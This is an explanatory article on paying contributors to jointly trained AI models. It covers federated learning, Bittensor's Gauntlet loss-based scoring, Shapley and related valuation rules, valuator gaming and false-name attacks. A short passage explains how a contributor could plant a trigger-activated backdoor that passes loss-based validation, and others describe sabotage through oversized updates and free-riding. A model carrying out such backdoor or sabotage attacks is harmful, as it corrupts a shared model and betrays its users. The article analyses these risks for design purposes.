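# Paying contributors to open AI systems: fairness, gaming and safety

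## Who supplies an open AI system and what payment is meant to do

Building an AI model takes data, computing power and, in some projects, other finished models. Usually one company buys or collects all of this and owns the result. Some models are instead built jointly by companies, volunteers or strangers on the internet, and several of these projects pay the parties, or propose to, according to how much each one added. A *contributor* is any party that supplies data, computing power or a finished model to a shared system. Paying by measured contribution raises the machine learning problem of working out how much each party added to a jointly built system. It also raises an older problem in economics, because people who know how their contributions are measured will act on that knowledge.

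### Training a model, alone and in a group

A model is a long list of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, with a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output. Training means setting the weights. To train a language model, the trainer feeds in some text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and computes the *loss*, a number that measures the error. The trainer then uses calculus to find the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The trainer shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with new text. The new weights are θ − αg, where θ is the old weights, g is the gradient and α sets the size of the step.

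A model can reach a low loss on its training data by memorising it, so trainers set some examples aside as a *test set* and judge the model on those, which leaves fewer examples for training. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes a project whose engineers trained candidate models on 60% of the data, compared them on another 20% and left the last 20% untouched. They then retrained with the best settings on 80%, tested on the untouched 20%, and finally trained on all the data. The final models were probably the best, but nobody could check because no unseen data remained. Anyone who pays for contributions by their effect on test results faces the same trade-off.

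In *federated learning*, several parties train one model without pooling their data. Each computes a gradient on its own machines and sends only that to a coordinator, who averages the gradients, updates the shared model and sends the update back for the next round. Gradients are too big to send every round over ordinary internet connections, so participants in public training runs compress the change they computed locally into a much smaller *pseudo-gradient* and submit that.

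### Three arrangements

Oldenhof and colleagues describe MELLODDY, a federation of ten competing pharmaceutical companies. It ran for three years on €18 million from the European Union and the industry, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022). The companies held decades of laboratory measurements of how small molecules behave, all of them trade secrets. The results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports a total of more than 2.6 billion data points on over 21 million molecules. The companies trained the lower part of a model together, and each kept a private upper part for its own prediction tasks. A cryptographic procedure called secure aggregation let the coordinator add up the companies' model updates without seeing any individual one.

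The companies received no money for their data, but each got a somewhat better model. At sorting molecules into active and inactive, federated models typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives starting scores of 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1, so a company at 0.70 would have moved to about 0.712.

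Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* that this kind of cost-sharing works while members are vetted and roughly alike, but breaks down once they differ widely in the quality and amount of their data. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists a plan to offer MELLODDY's technology to the rest of the industry for a fee, and Oldenhof and colleagues point out that members who sell a joint model must agree on how to divide the proceeds. MELLODDY's engineers considered scoring contributions, but secure aggregation hides the information a scorer would need, and they left the matter to future work. Barter remains common in the industry. According to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, Eli Lilly's TuneLab platform gives other companies access to Lilly's models, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their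 data.

Token payment works among strangers. It uses a *blockchain*, a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement so that no single bookkeeper controls it. A *token* is a unit of value on that ledger, which its owner can sell for ordinary money. *Stake* is tokens that a participant puts at risk as a pledge of good conduct. A system is *permissionless* if nobody decides who may register. The largest network that applies these ideas to AI is Bittensor. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025), two researchers at the rival company FLock.io, explain how it divides its newly issued tokens. *Miners*, who do the work, get 41%. *Validators*, who score the work and so determine the payments, get another 41%, and the creator of each sub-market gets 18%. When validators disagree, the scores of those with more stake count for more.

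Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, used Bittensor to train a language model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. They had no control over who registered or on what hardware. In each round every participant had to upload a pseudo-gradient before a deadline. A validator picked a few participants at random and measured the shared model's loss on a sample of training text, first without and then with the participant's update Δ:

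score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here L is the loss and β is a small scaling factor. A positive score means the update helped. The validator combined each participant's rankings from many rounds into a running rating, then converted the ratings into shares of the payment that add up to one. Lidin and colleagues named the scheme Gauntlet.

In the remaining arrangement, a company has trained a model on books or songs, and the authors are paid whenever the model's output draws on their work. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, which has four parties: the author, the developer who trains and runs the model, the user who receives its output, and an independent attributor. For each piece of generated text, the attributor applies an *attribution method*, a technique that estimates how strongly particular training examples influenced the text, and ranks all the examples.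 The top *k* examples split the payment equally. If *k* is 1,000 and 720 of the top passages come from outside authors, those authors share 72 cents of every dollar, and the developer keeps the 28 cents that fall to material it owns or can use for free. The paper lists academic researchers, attribution firms and two music-rights societies, STIM in Sweden and SOCAN in Canada, among those who call for such payment. Unlike the drug companies in MELLODDY, the authors have not joined a project, and the model may be entirely closed, but the payer still has to work out how much each party added.

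### What openness changes

"Open" can mean that anyone may join the work or that anyone may use the result. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight successor to the Gauntlet run, is open in both senses. Its developers admitted participants without approval and released the weights under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). In practice, participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) puts their number at about twenty.

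An AI system that anyone can help train is not necessarily open for anyone to use. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer graphics cards, which joined and left at will. Each machine held one slice of the model, and no party ever had all the weights. The weights are kept divided for economic reasons. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) argues that such collaborations cannot grow large unless contributors can recover training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars, and it is hard to charge for a model that anyone may copy.

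A model that anyone can download is no reward for helping to build it, because people who contributed nothing get it too, so the incentive has to come entirely from money. Letting anyone join also removes a safeguard that MELLODDY did not have to pay for. Oldenhof and colleagues judged that its members had no real incentive to corrupt the shared model as long as they needed a good one themselves. But someone who contributes for tokens and sells them the same day may never use the model.

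Open training is still small in scale. In October 2026, the Decentralization Research Center published a map of alternatives to concentrated AI, covering nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. The center concluded that frontier training remains concentrated.

### What a payment rule should achieve

Participants in a shared training run pay upfront for electricity, bandwidth and hardware and take on some risk to their privacy, while the benefits come late, are uncertain and go to everybody. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, call this the participation dilemma. It is worst for the contributors a project most wants, such as a hospital with excellent records, which would mainly be improving the models of hospitals with poor records.

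A payment rule has to attract enough participants. If contributor *i* bears a cost *cᵢ* and receives a payment *pᵢ*, then *pᵢ* must be at least *cᵢ* for everyone the project wants to keep. The budget must also balance, meaning that total payments cannot exceed what the payer has. Shares should be fair, which on most accounts means that contributors who add the same get the same, and one who adds nothing gets nothing. The rule should also be *truthful*, meaning that no party gains by misreporting its data or its costs.

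These aims conflict. Suppose a payer needs one update and asks contributors A and B for bids. The update would cost A 6 and B 10. If the payer gives the lowest bidder whatever it asked for, A will guess at B's cost and bid 9. If the payer instead gives the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid, A can do no better than bid 6, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it gets. This is the simplest case of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe as a standard truthful auction. The payer now spends 10 on work that cost A 6, and a project on a tight budget may not have the extra 4. Gauntlet solves the budget problem by dividing a fixed pool, so one participant's gain is another's loss and no participant can be sure that its share will cover its electricity bill.

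The last aim, a safe model, is different in kind from the others. Fairness, truthfulness, participation and budget are all relations between payments, costs and some measure of value. Safety affects payments under such a rule only if someone includes it in that measure.

### Four ways for payment to go wrong

Payment can go wrong without anyone cheating. Lidin and colleagues found that a participant who did the same thing in neighbouring rounds could get very different loss scores. More measurement helps with this kind of measurement error. Within a single round, the ranking of participants did track the quality of their work, so Gauntlet relies on rankings gathered over many rounds.

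More measurement does not prevent *gaming*, which means raising one's payment by increasing the measure without increasing the value it should track. Song and colleagues imagine a hospital that buys model updates from several clinics, two of which are the same operator using different names. Even if the updates are good and improve the hospital's model, the operator is paid twice.

*Free-riding* is taking the shared model, or a payment for it, without contributing. In its simplest form in federated learning, as Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe it, a participant sends back the model it has just received, perhaps with a little noise added as a disguise. Training usually still converges, but the model is worse than it would have been, and the free-rider has benefited from the honest participants' work.

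In *sabotage*, the saboteur aims to damage the model and may not care about payment. Lidin and colleagues give the example of a participant who submits one enormous update, which can ruin the average before the participant's rating has had time to fall. They defended against this by rescaling all updates to the same size before averaging, which does not help determine what each participant deserves.

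Song and colleagues separate *model integrity*, whether the model survives an attack, from *mechanism integrity*, whether the money went to those who added value. The operator with two names misdirects payments without harming the model. The saboteur can ruin the model in a single round while earning almost nothing.

### The argument for paying by contribution

Lidin and colleagues hope for AI models "sustained by market-driven incentives". The reasoning behind that hope is simple enough to set out in steps:

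1. The value that each contributor adds to a model can be defined as a number.
2. Contributors are who they claim to be and give what they claim to give.
3. The payer measures that value honestly.
4. The measure covers everything that matters about the model.
5. Therefore, if the payer gives each party what it adds, self-interest will lead the parties to build a good model.

The first premise is more than a technicality, because even the Shapley value, a well-known candidate for the number, depends on someone first choosing what counts as a good model. The Shapley value averages what a party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. The second premise was easy to satisfy in MELLODDY, where lawyers and auditors knew all ten members by name, but in a permissionless run it has to hold for people nobody has met.

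The third premise is easy to overlook because the payer usually designs the rule. Gauntlet's validators earn tokens themselves, and the one with the most stake chose whose updates entered the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI, the developer of Covenant-72B, left Bittensor in April 2026. The company alleged that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of the network and a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, had suspended the flow of new tokens to Covenant's sub-market. Steeves replied that he has no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). In payment by attribution, the attributor may be impartial, but the developer who owes the money controls how the model is trained.

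The fourth premise can fail while the other three hold. Gauntlet's main score is the change in loss on a sample of ordinary training text. Suppose a known and otherwise honest participant submits an update that lowers this loss but also plants a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The sample is very unlikely to contain the trigger, so an honest validator would pay in full.

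## Measuring what a contributor adds, and who decides what counts as value

The argument for paying by contribution assumes that what each party adds can be expressed as a number. To find that number, a payer has to compare the model it has with the models it would have had without some of the parties. This requires a score for every model that some subset of the parties could have built, and a rule that turns those scores into one figure per party. Game theorists have worked on the rule since the 1950s and have good answers, but most of the difficulty comes from the scores.

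### Three hospitals

A *utility function* U gives each group S of contributors a score, U(S), which is usually the test result of a model trained on that group's data alone. The function consists of a training procedure, which turns the data into a model, and a metric, which scores the model.

Suppose that three hospitals, A, B and C, train a diagnostic model together, and let U be the number of percentage points by which a model beats guesswork on a test set. A and B hold similar records of common illnesses. C holds records of rare ones, which are useless for training on their own but valuable next to the others' data. With no data the score is 0. The other scores are:

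| Group | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 18 |

A contributor's *marginal contribution* to a group is the change in the group's utility when the contributor joins. Hospital A adds 10 points if the group is empty, 2 if only B is already in it, 16 if only C is, and 2 if both are. A payment rule has to combine these four values.

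The *leave-one-out value* uses only the last of the four. With N standing for all the contributors, it is

U(N) − U(N without i)

for contributor i. A and B get 2 each and C gets 6. These add up to 10, although the model is worth 18. A and B can stand in for each other, so each looks almost dispensable while the other is present, and 8 points go to nobody.

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, published the best-known alternative in 1953. The *Shapley value* averages a contributor's marginal contributions over all the orders of joining, and three hospitals can join in six:

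| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 4 |

As Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, point out, the same average can run over groups instead of orders:

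φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) ]

Here n is the number of contributors, |S| is the size of the group S, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The *Banzhaf value*, which began as a measure of power in voting systems, gives every group the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, instead of averaging over orders. A's four marginal contributions are 10, 2, 16 and 2, so A gets 7.5, and so does B. C's are 0, 6, 6 and 6, so C gets 4.5. The total is 19.5, more than the model is worth.

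All three rules are examples of a *semivalue*, a weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weight depends only on the size of the group:

ψᵢ = Σ over S of w(|S|) × [ U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) ]

The weights are never negative and sum to one. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the group of all the other contributors. Shapley divides it equally among group sizes. With a hundred contributors, groups of fewer than ten others therefore get a tenth of the weight. Banzhaf divides it equally among groups, and because there are far more middle-sized groups than small ones, the small ones together get almost none.

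If the payer has 18 to distribute and scales each method's values to add up to that total, C gets 10.8 under leave-one-out, about 4.15 under Banzhaf and 4 under Shapley. The choice of method alone can therefore more than double a hospital's payment.

### What the axioms mean for pay

The Shapley value is popular because it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, each of which a contributor or payer might insist on.

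*Efficiency* means that the values add up to the utility of the full group, less the utility of no data at all. A payer who earns 18 from the model pays out 18. The usual fairness conditions are *symmetry*, which gives two parties equal pay if they add the same amount to every group they could join, and the *null player* axiom, which gives nothing to a party that adds nothing to any group. A and B therefore get the same pay. C's data scores 0 alone, but C is not a null player because it adds 6 to any group that already has a member. *Linearity* means that if the utility is the sum of two tests, each party's pay is the sum of what it would earn on each test separately. A payer can therefore value contributions one test question at a time and add up the results. If the payer gave a safety test 30% of the weight, each party's pay would be 30% of its safety value plus 70% of its value on everything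 else.

The other semivalues keep symmetry, the null player axiom and linearity, but not efficiency. This doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants to rank training examples and discard the worst. But someone paying contributors has to rescale the values to fit the budget, which breaks linearity.

These axioms settle how to divide the score once somebody has supplied U. They do not restrict U itself.

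### The same model, the opposite payment

Hospital C's records are too narrow to train a usable model on their own. Suppose the payer decides that no single hospital can train a usable model, perhaps because no clinic would rely on a model trained in one place. Every model trained by one hospital then gets a utility of 0, the same as an untrained model. The scores for two and three hospitals don't change, and neither does the final model.

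The Shapley values for A, B and C change from 7, 7 and 4 to 5.33, 5.33 and 7.33, so C goes from the lowest paid of the three to the highest paid. Under the new rule, whoever joins first gets no credit, and whoever joins second gets credit for everything the pair can do. When C joins second, it now adds 16 instead of 6, while A and B each lose the 10 points they used to earn by joining first.

The payer could defend either version. A model that A could have trained and used without the others has some value, but one could fairly object that nobody would have deployed it. The data and the final model are the same either way, so they give no reason to choose one version over the other.

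Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, base their criticism on the analyst's freedom to choose a utility function. They take the set of all utility functions that a reasonable analyst could defend for the same task and measure how much a person's pay can vary depending on which one is used. They study three such sets.

Some value functions differ only in how they treat small groups of records. Suppose an analyst fits a standard regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. The regression has no unique solution for groups of fewer than 100 records, yet the Shapley formula needs a score for each of those groups. The analyst could switch to a modified method that works on little data, or treat the small groups as worthless. Diehl and Wilson found that OpenDataVal, a widely used data valuation package, skips groups of fewer than five records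 by default, whatever the dataset.

Another set contains functions that rank all models identically but space their scores differently. For example, squared error and its square root always pick the same best model, so an engineer choosing a model has no reason to prefer either. The choice still affects the payments. If the payer squares every score in the original hospital example and rescales so that the full model is still worth 18, the Shapley values become 5.89 for A and B and 6.22 for C. This is a second reversal, and this time every group's model keeps its place in the ranking.

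The remaining set concerns the cost of mistakes. For a yes-or-no prediction, a model's *net benefit* is

T − [p / (1 − p)] × F

where T is its rate of true positives, F its rate of false positives, and p expresses how bad a false alarm is. At p = 0.5 one false alarm cancels one correct detection. At p = 0.6 it cancels one and a half. In medicine or lending, reasonable people disagree by more than that.

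### How a biased valuator can search

A *valuator* is whoever computes the values. Diehl and Wilson define three measures of favourability, which describe how much a valuator could help a chosen person or group. One is the total value that the group receives, which matters when pay is proportional to value. Another is a person's rank in the dataset, which matters when only the top contributors get credit. The last is the fraction of the group that remains after the payer discards the lowest-valued data. The gap between the best and worst results within a set of defensible utility functions shows how much the valuator can change the outcome by choosing among them.

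Finding the function that best suits the favourite takes little compute. If there are only a few candidates, the valuator computes the values under each and picks one. If there are many, the structure of semivalues helps. For example, one rule treats groups below a cut-off size as untrained, and the valuator can choose the cut-off. While estimating the values once, the valuator stores, for each person and each group size, the average score of groups with and without that person. The valuator can then test another cut-off by replacing some stored averages with the untrained score and adding up again, without retraining any model.

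With net benefit, the most favourable p is even easier to find. A group's value is its value on true positives minus p/(1 − p) times its value on false positives. This is linear in p/(1 − p), so the most favourable p lies at one end of the permitted range.

Diehl and Wilson tried this on five public datasets, using simple regression models and treating each person's record as a separate contributor. They varied one choice at a time. On a credit dataset, varying the cut-off for small groups up to a tenth of the data could move the median person's payout by about five times the average payout, and some people's by as much as fifteen times. The valuator could also raise or lower the total for randomly chosen groups holding 10% of the records, so the shifts did not cancel out within groups. Under a rule that discards the bottom tenth of records, changing the utility function would change whether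 2% to 5% of records were kept.

These figures are extremes. They compare each person's best case with their worst, and no single rule can give everybody the best case because Shapley payouts add up to a fixed total. The figures also come from small models and single records. Ten drug companies that each hold millions of measurements are in a better position, because each already has a working model that a payer could hardly justify treating as untrained. No such model exists for a single person's credit record. The more finely a project divides its contributors, the more the calculation depends on groups too small for anyone to know what their score should be.

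The Banzhaf value was much steadier than the Shapley value when Diehl and Wilson varied the treatment of small groups, but about as unstable when they varied the spacing of scores or the penalty for mistakes. Its steadiness depends on having enough contributors. In the hospital example, the untrained rule moves C's Banzhaf value from 4.5 to 9.5, because three quarters of the weight falls on marginal contributions that the rule can alter. With ten hospitals, only 2% of the Banzhaf weight would fall on such contributions, compared with 20% of the Shapley weight.

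Leave-one-out avoids the small-group problem because it uses only the full model and the models with one party missing. The hospitals get 2, 2 and 6 whether or not a single party counts as untrained. Respacing the scores also cannot change the ranking it gives. But a project that chooses it has to accept that A and B, whose data could replace each other, earn little.

### The metric and the test set

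A payer who settles the treatment of small groups still has to choose a metric and a test. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) compared two standard metrics for yes-or-no predictions as ways of judging which training examples matter. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The F1 score rewards a model for finding the positive cases without raising false alarms, and gives no credit for correct negatives.

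To check, Tamine and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The Shapley rankings under the two metrics correlated at 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset, −0.19 on Titanic passenger data and −0.47 on a credit dataset. At −0.47, nearly three quarters of all pairs of examples swap order when the payer switches metric. Banzhaf rankings were steadier than Shapley's on seven of the eight datasets, with correlations of 0.94 on the Titanic data and 0.87 on the credit data, and less steady on the eighth. The experiments used only 100 training examples and 50 test examples from each dataset, so larger samples might give milder results. They still confirm by a different route that Diehl and Wilson's problem also arises with ordinary utility functions.

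Even with the metric fixed, whoever assembles the test set partly decides how the money is divided. By linearity, a party's value on the whole test is the sum of its values on the separate questions, so a test with many questions about common illnesses shifts money towards A and B, and one with many rare cases shifts it towards C.

Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, studied a subtler change. They kept the same test examples but added small random errors to the inputs, as a data holder might do to protect privacy. Their model classifies each new case using the five most similar training cases, which makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. The errors shrank the values towards zero rather than moving them randomly, and fewer training examples had a positive value.

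Shapley values drop partly because they add up to the model's score, which a noisier test lowers. The rest of the drop occurs because a small error can change which training cases are nearest to a test case, so the credit goes to different people. Shen and colleagues found that test cases near the boundary between two classes were mainly responsible for the shrinking range, and test cases far from it for the loss of positive values. If a payer divides a fixed sum in proportion to the values, shrinking them all by the same factor leaves everyone's share unchanged. Values that cross zero are a harder problem, because some contributors lose their pay over errors in someone else's data.

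They also propose a correction that rescales the two groups of values to the spread they had under the clean test, then shifts them until the share of positive values matches the original. On six real datasets this brought the values much closer to the clean ones. But the correction needs the clean values as its target, and a payer whose test set was noisy from the start does not have them.

Routine preparation of the training data has similar effects. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, removed some entries from nine public datasets and filled the gaps in twelve common ways, such as inserting the average or copying from similar records. They then valued the data with four methods, including leave-one-out and Banzhaf. Any two ways of filling the gaps led to different rankings. In one case, with 30% of entries missing from a survey about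 contraception, the correlation between two rankings was 0.32, so about a third of all pairs changed places. Uncommon kinds of people, such as women with many children in the contraception survey, also tended to get lower values, plausibly because the methods were tested on a sample of the general population, where such people are rare. This is the opposite of what C gets under the untrained rule, so a hospital deciding whether to share rare records cannot easily tell which to expect.

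### Estimating the numbers

The hospital example assumed that every score was already known. In practice, getting each score means training a model, and an exact Shapley value needs a score for every possible group. Ten companies form 1,023 groups. The roughly twenty participants in Covenant-72B would form more than a million, each with its own 72-billion-weight model to train. This exponential growth is inherent in the problem. Jia and Pei (2026) note in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* that exact computation is #P-hard for general games, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems that computer scientists do not expect any fast method to solve.

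The usual workaround is for the payer to draw some joining orders at random and average what each contributor adds across them. If the payer of the three hospitals draws only the orders A, B, C and C, A, B, the estimates are 13 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. The estimates always add up to 18, but here A earns six and a half times as much as B, even though the two are interchangeable. Drawing more orders brings the estimates closer to 7, 7 and 4. With sampling, the fairness that the axioms guarantee holds only on average, and a contributor may notice that its payment came from a single sample of orders.

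*Truncation* saves more work. Each newcomer usually adds less as a group grows, so the payer stops partway through an order once the additions become negligible and records zero for everyone who has not yet joined. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes this as part of the original method for valuing data. Truncation suits contributors with similar data but is riskier for a party like C. If the payer stopped as soon as somebody added no more than 2 points, in the order A, B, C it would stop after B and record nothing for C, whose records would have added 6.

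Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining altogether. Their method divides one ordinary training run into its small steps and works out who deserves credit for each. In a single step the weights move very little, so the change in test loss is almost exactly the slope of the loss times the size of the move. On that approximation each training example's effect is separate from the others' and does not depend on who else is in the batch. Every joining order then gives the same answer, and there is nothing left to average. The value of example z is

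Σ over steps t of α × [ g(test) · g(z) ]

where α is the step size, g(test) is the gradient on the test text at step t, g(z) is the gradient on the example, and the dot measures how far the two point in the same direction. If adjusting the model to suit z also suits the test text, z earns credit. The sum runs over the steps in which the trainer used z.

On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this approximation of the change in loss was typically off by less than 10%, and a more elaborate version by less than 4%. With enough memory, the simple version takes no longer than normal training. Wang and colleagues used it on a large, already filtered collection of text and found that about 16% of the material had a negative value, and that the model learned faster without it. They also found that general text received most of its credit early in training and specialised text later, so the date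 of a contribution affects its price.

Gauntlet's loss score works on a similar scale: it is a participant's marginal contribution to an empty group in a single round.

A single-run estimate measures something different from what the hospitals first asked about. Leave-one-out compares the real model with the one that would exist if a party had never joined. The single-run method follows the model that was actually trained and adds up the immediate effect of each step, without accounting for how later steps would have gone if an early contributor had been missing. This helps with payment because nobody has to decide what a model trained on three records is worth; a small group produces a smaller step. The results still depend on the choice of test text.

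### Noise, and what averaging can do about it

Training involves chance, so the same group of contributors can produce models with different scores. The weights of a semivalue determine how much of that noise reaches the payments. Suppose the payer measures the model of A and B at 14 when it should be 12. C's leave-one-out value falls from 6 to 4, its Shapley value from 4 to 3.33 and its Banzhaf value from 4.5 to 4, because leave-one-out puts its whole weight on that measurement, Shapley a third and Banzhaf a quarter. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proves that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues, meaning the amount of noise in the scores that it can absorb before two clearly different contributors might swap ranks.

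A contributor's data can also change from one request to the next. Jia and Pei describe a market in which each hospital, for privacy and licensing reasons, supplies a random batch of 500 records per request. Because the Shapley value varies with the batch, they propose reporting its average and variance. In their example with three providers, one provider's estimated value is the highest at 4.5 on the first draw but falls to 2.5 on the second, one point below another provider's.

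In federated learning, a participant's share of the reward also depends on how the coordinator combines the updates. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, simulated more than 20,000 federations of three or five participants on image recognition tasks. They used eight standard rules for combining updates, some designed to speed up training and some to resist bad updates. With the same data and objective, changing the rule could change a participant's share by up to half the total reward. No rule was best overall. When participants held very different amounts of data, the worst-treated participant's share was off by roughly a tenth of the total reward or more on three of the four image collections, even under the best rule. When they held almost equal amounts, equal pay came closer to the paper's benchmark than any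 of the calculated payments.

A follow-up, *FEDRANDOM* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026), tries to reduce the problem by averaging. The coordinator picks one of five rules at random in every round, repeats the entire training run 30 times, and pays each participant its average share. The spread between runs was at most a quarter of the spread across the eight separate rules. The average also came closer to the yardstick in 33 of 36 settings, though often only slightly. In one typical setting, the distance fell from 0.245 to 0.214.

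The method requires dozens of extra training runs, which may be acceptable for a handful of companies training a small model but hardly for anyone training a large one. Another problem is that the payments are judged by how closely they match the size of each participant's dataset. If size is the right measure of contribution, the coordinator can pay by size and skip the calculation. Otherwise, a close match shows only that the payments are steadier, not that they are right. Paying by size also gives participants a reason to overstate how much data they have.

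More stable contribution scores would not help if they measured the wrong thing, and Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that they do in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*. They gave five participants comparable data and corrupted the labels by degrees, from none for the first participant to completely random for the fifth. A popular fast approximation of the Shapley value gave the first participant 20.3% of the credit and the fifth 18.9%. It gave the most, 21.8%, to the fourth, most of whose labels were scrambled. These are averages over ten repetitions, and the differences are well within the variation between repetitions. A much simpler score, which only measures how closely the direction of each participant's update matches that of the combined update, ranked all five correctly. But when the participants held very different amounts of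 data, the simpler score mostly reflected the amounts. The result covers one approximation and one image task, so it does not show that the Shapley value itself is flawed, but a federation would use the approximation.

### Replies to the criticism

The simplest response is to fix the utility function in advance. Before anyone sees the results, the parties agree on the test set, the metric, and how to treat small groups and fill gaps, and then pay whatever comes out. This stops the valuator from searching afterwards for choices that produce the result it wants. To fix the function, Diehl and Wilson suggest records that trace each choice to its origin, specifications that the contributors settle by consensus, and official standards for particular fields. They doubt that openness is enough if the valuator can still choose freely.

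Choosing the rule in advance does not make it neutral. A payer who knows that C holds rare records can predict that the untrained rule will favour C. So can the hospitals, and A and B will presumably vote against it. They would then in effect be bargaining over pay, which is perhaps as it should be, provided that all three have a vote. But the contributors who lose most from a badly chosen utility function tend to be individuals whose records somebody else collected, and nobody consults them. Contributors can also game a rule more easily when they know it in advance.

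Another reply is to report ranges instead of single numbers. Across the three versions of the Shapley calculation above, A and B each get between 5.33 and 7, and C gets between 4 and 7.33. The minimums add up to 14.67 points, which are due whichever version is right, so the payer could pay them immediately and negotiate only the remaining 3.33. That seems more honest than choosing one version and reporting it to two decimals.

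Ranges can be computed with little extra work. Tamine and colleagues show that two values per training example are enough to reconstruct the ranking under any metric in a family that includes many common ones. If each example is plotted as a point using its two values, changing the metric changes the direction along which the points are ranked. Their robustness score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far that direction can turn before a given number of pairs swap places. It requires no further training, so a payer could compute it before deciding whether to pay by rank. But a range covers only the choices that somebody varied, and this score doesn't measure sensitivity to the test set or to how gaps are filled.

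Naggita and LaChance propose the *DValCard*, a short standard form to accompany a set of data values. It covers where in the process the valuation took place, which data went in and how the engineers cleaned it, the method, model, metric and test data, what the resulting values look like, and which uses are inadvisable. On a sample card for a collection of handwritten digits, they report that after discarding the lowest-valued fifth of the data, the digit 5 made up only 0.2% of what was left, down from about a tenth. They therefore warn against using these values to choose training data. If payments were based on these values, the card would show people who contributed 5s why they were paid so little.

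Nobody has to fill in such a card, and Naggita and LaChance acknowledge that adoption will be hard to enforce. Although they propose the card, they think simple use of leave-one-out or Shapley values is unsuitable for setting fair pay, because buyers could adjust prices through small technical choices and because owners have to hand over their data before they learn what it is worth. For many practical cases they recommend agreeing on prices beforehand, independently of any model or metric. A hospital paid a fixed amount per record knows what it will earn before it joins, and it earns the same whether its records add 6 points to the model or none.

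## False identities, split datasets and copies

Every payment rule discussed so far starts from a list of contributors. In a permissionless run, that list holds whatever names people have registered, and one person can register several. Economists call this *false-name manipulation*, and computer scientists call it a Sybil attack. A Shapley value depends on the number of names as well as on what people supply, so contributors can change their pay by registering more names, without changing their data.

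### What a second name is good for

Suppose hospital A holds 1,000 patient records. It can *split* them by registering twice and submitting 500 different records under each name. The project then receives the same 1,000 records. It can *replicate* them by submitting all 1,000 under both names, which gives the project 2,000 records, half of them redundant. Or it can submit *near-copies*, altering the repeated records slightly, perhaps by adding noise to scans or rewording doctors' notes, so that a search for identical files doesn't find them. Someone with no records can submit copies of A's, which *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) calls a copier attack.

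Copies leave evidence because the submissions resemble each other, but when hospital A splits its dataset cleanly, the two halves look just like the records of two honest hospitals.

### Why splitting can pay

Suppose A holds a set of scans and the table that matches each scan to a patient, and B holds the patients' diagnoses. Neither can train a model alone, but together they can train one worth 1. Each is paid the average value they add across all possible orders of joining. Whoever joins second adds the whole value, so A and B each get 1/2. Now suppose A registers as two contributors, A1 with the scans and A2 with the table. Whoever joins last of the three adds the whole value. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3 and A collects 2/3.

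Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, published an example with these numbers in 2005, with companies in mind that form joint ventures over the internet. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, apply it to training data and give the general formula. If n parties are all indispensable, each gets 1/n. If one of them registers k names, there are n + k − 1 names and its share becomes k/(n + k − 1). Its pay has grown by a factor of

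nk / (n + k − 1)

If one of two indispensable companies registers two names, it earns 4/3 of its honest pay. If one of ten registers three names, it earns 2.5 times its honest pay. With enough names, a company takes almost the whole sum, however many partners it has.

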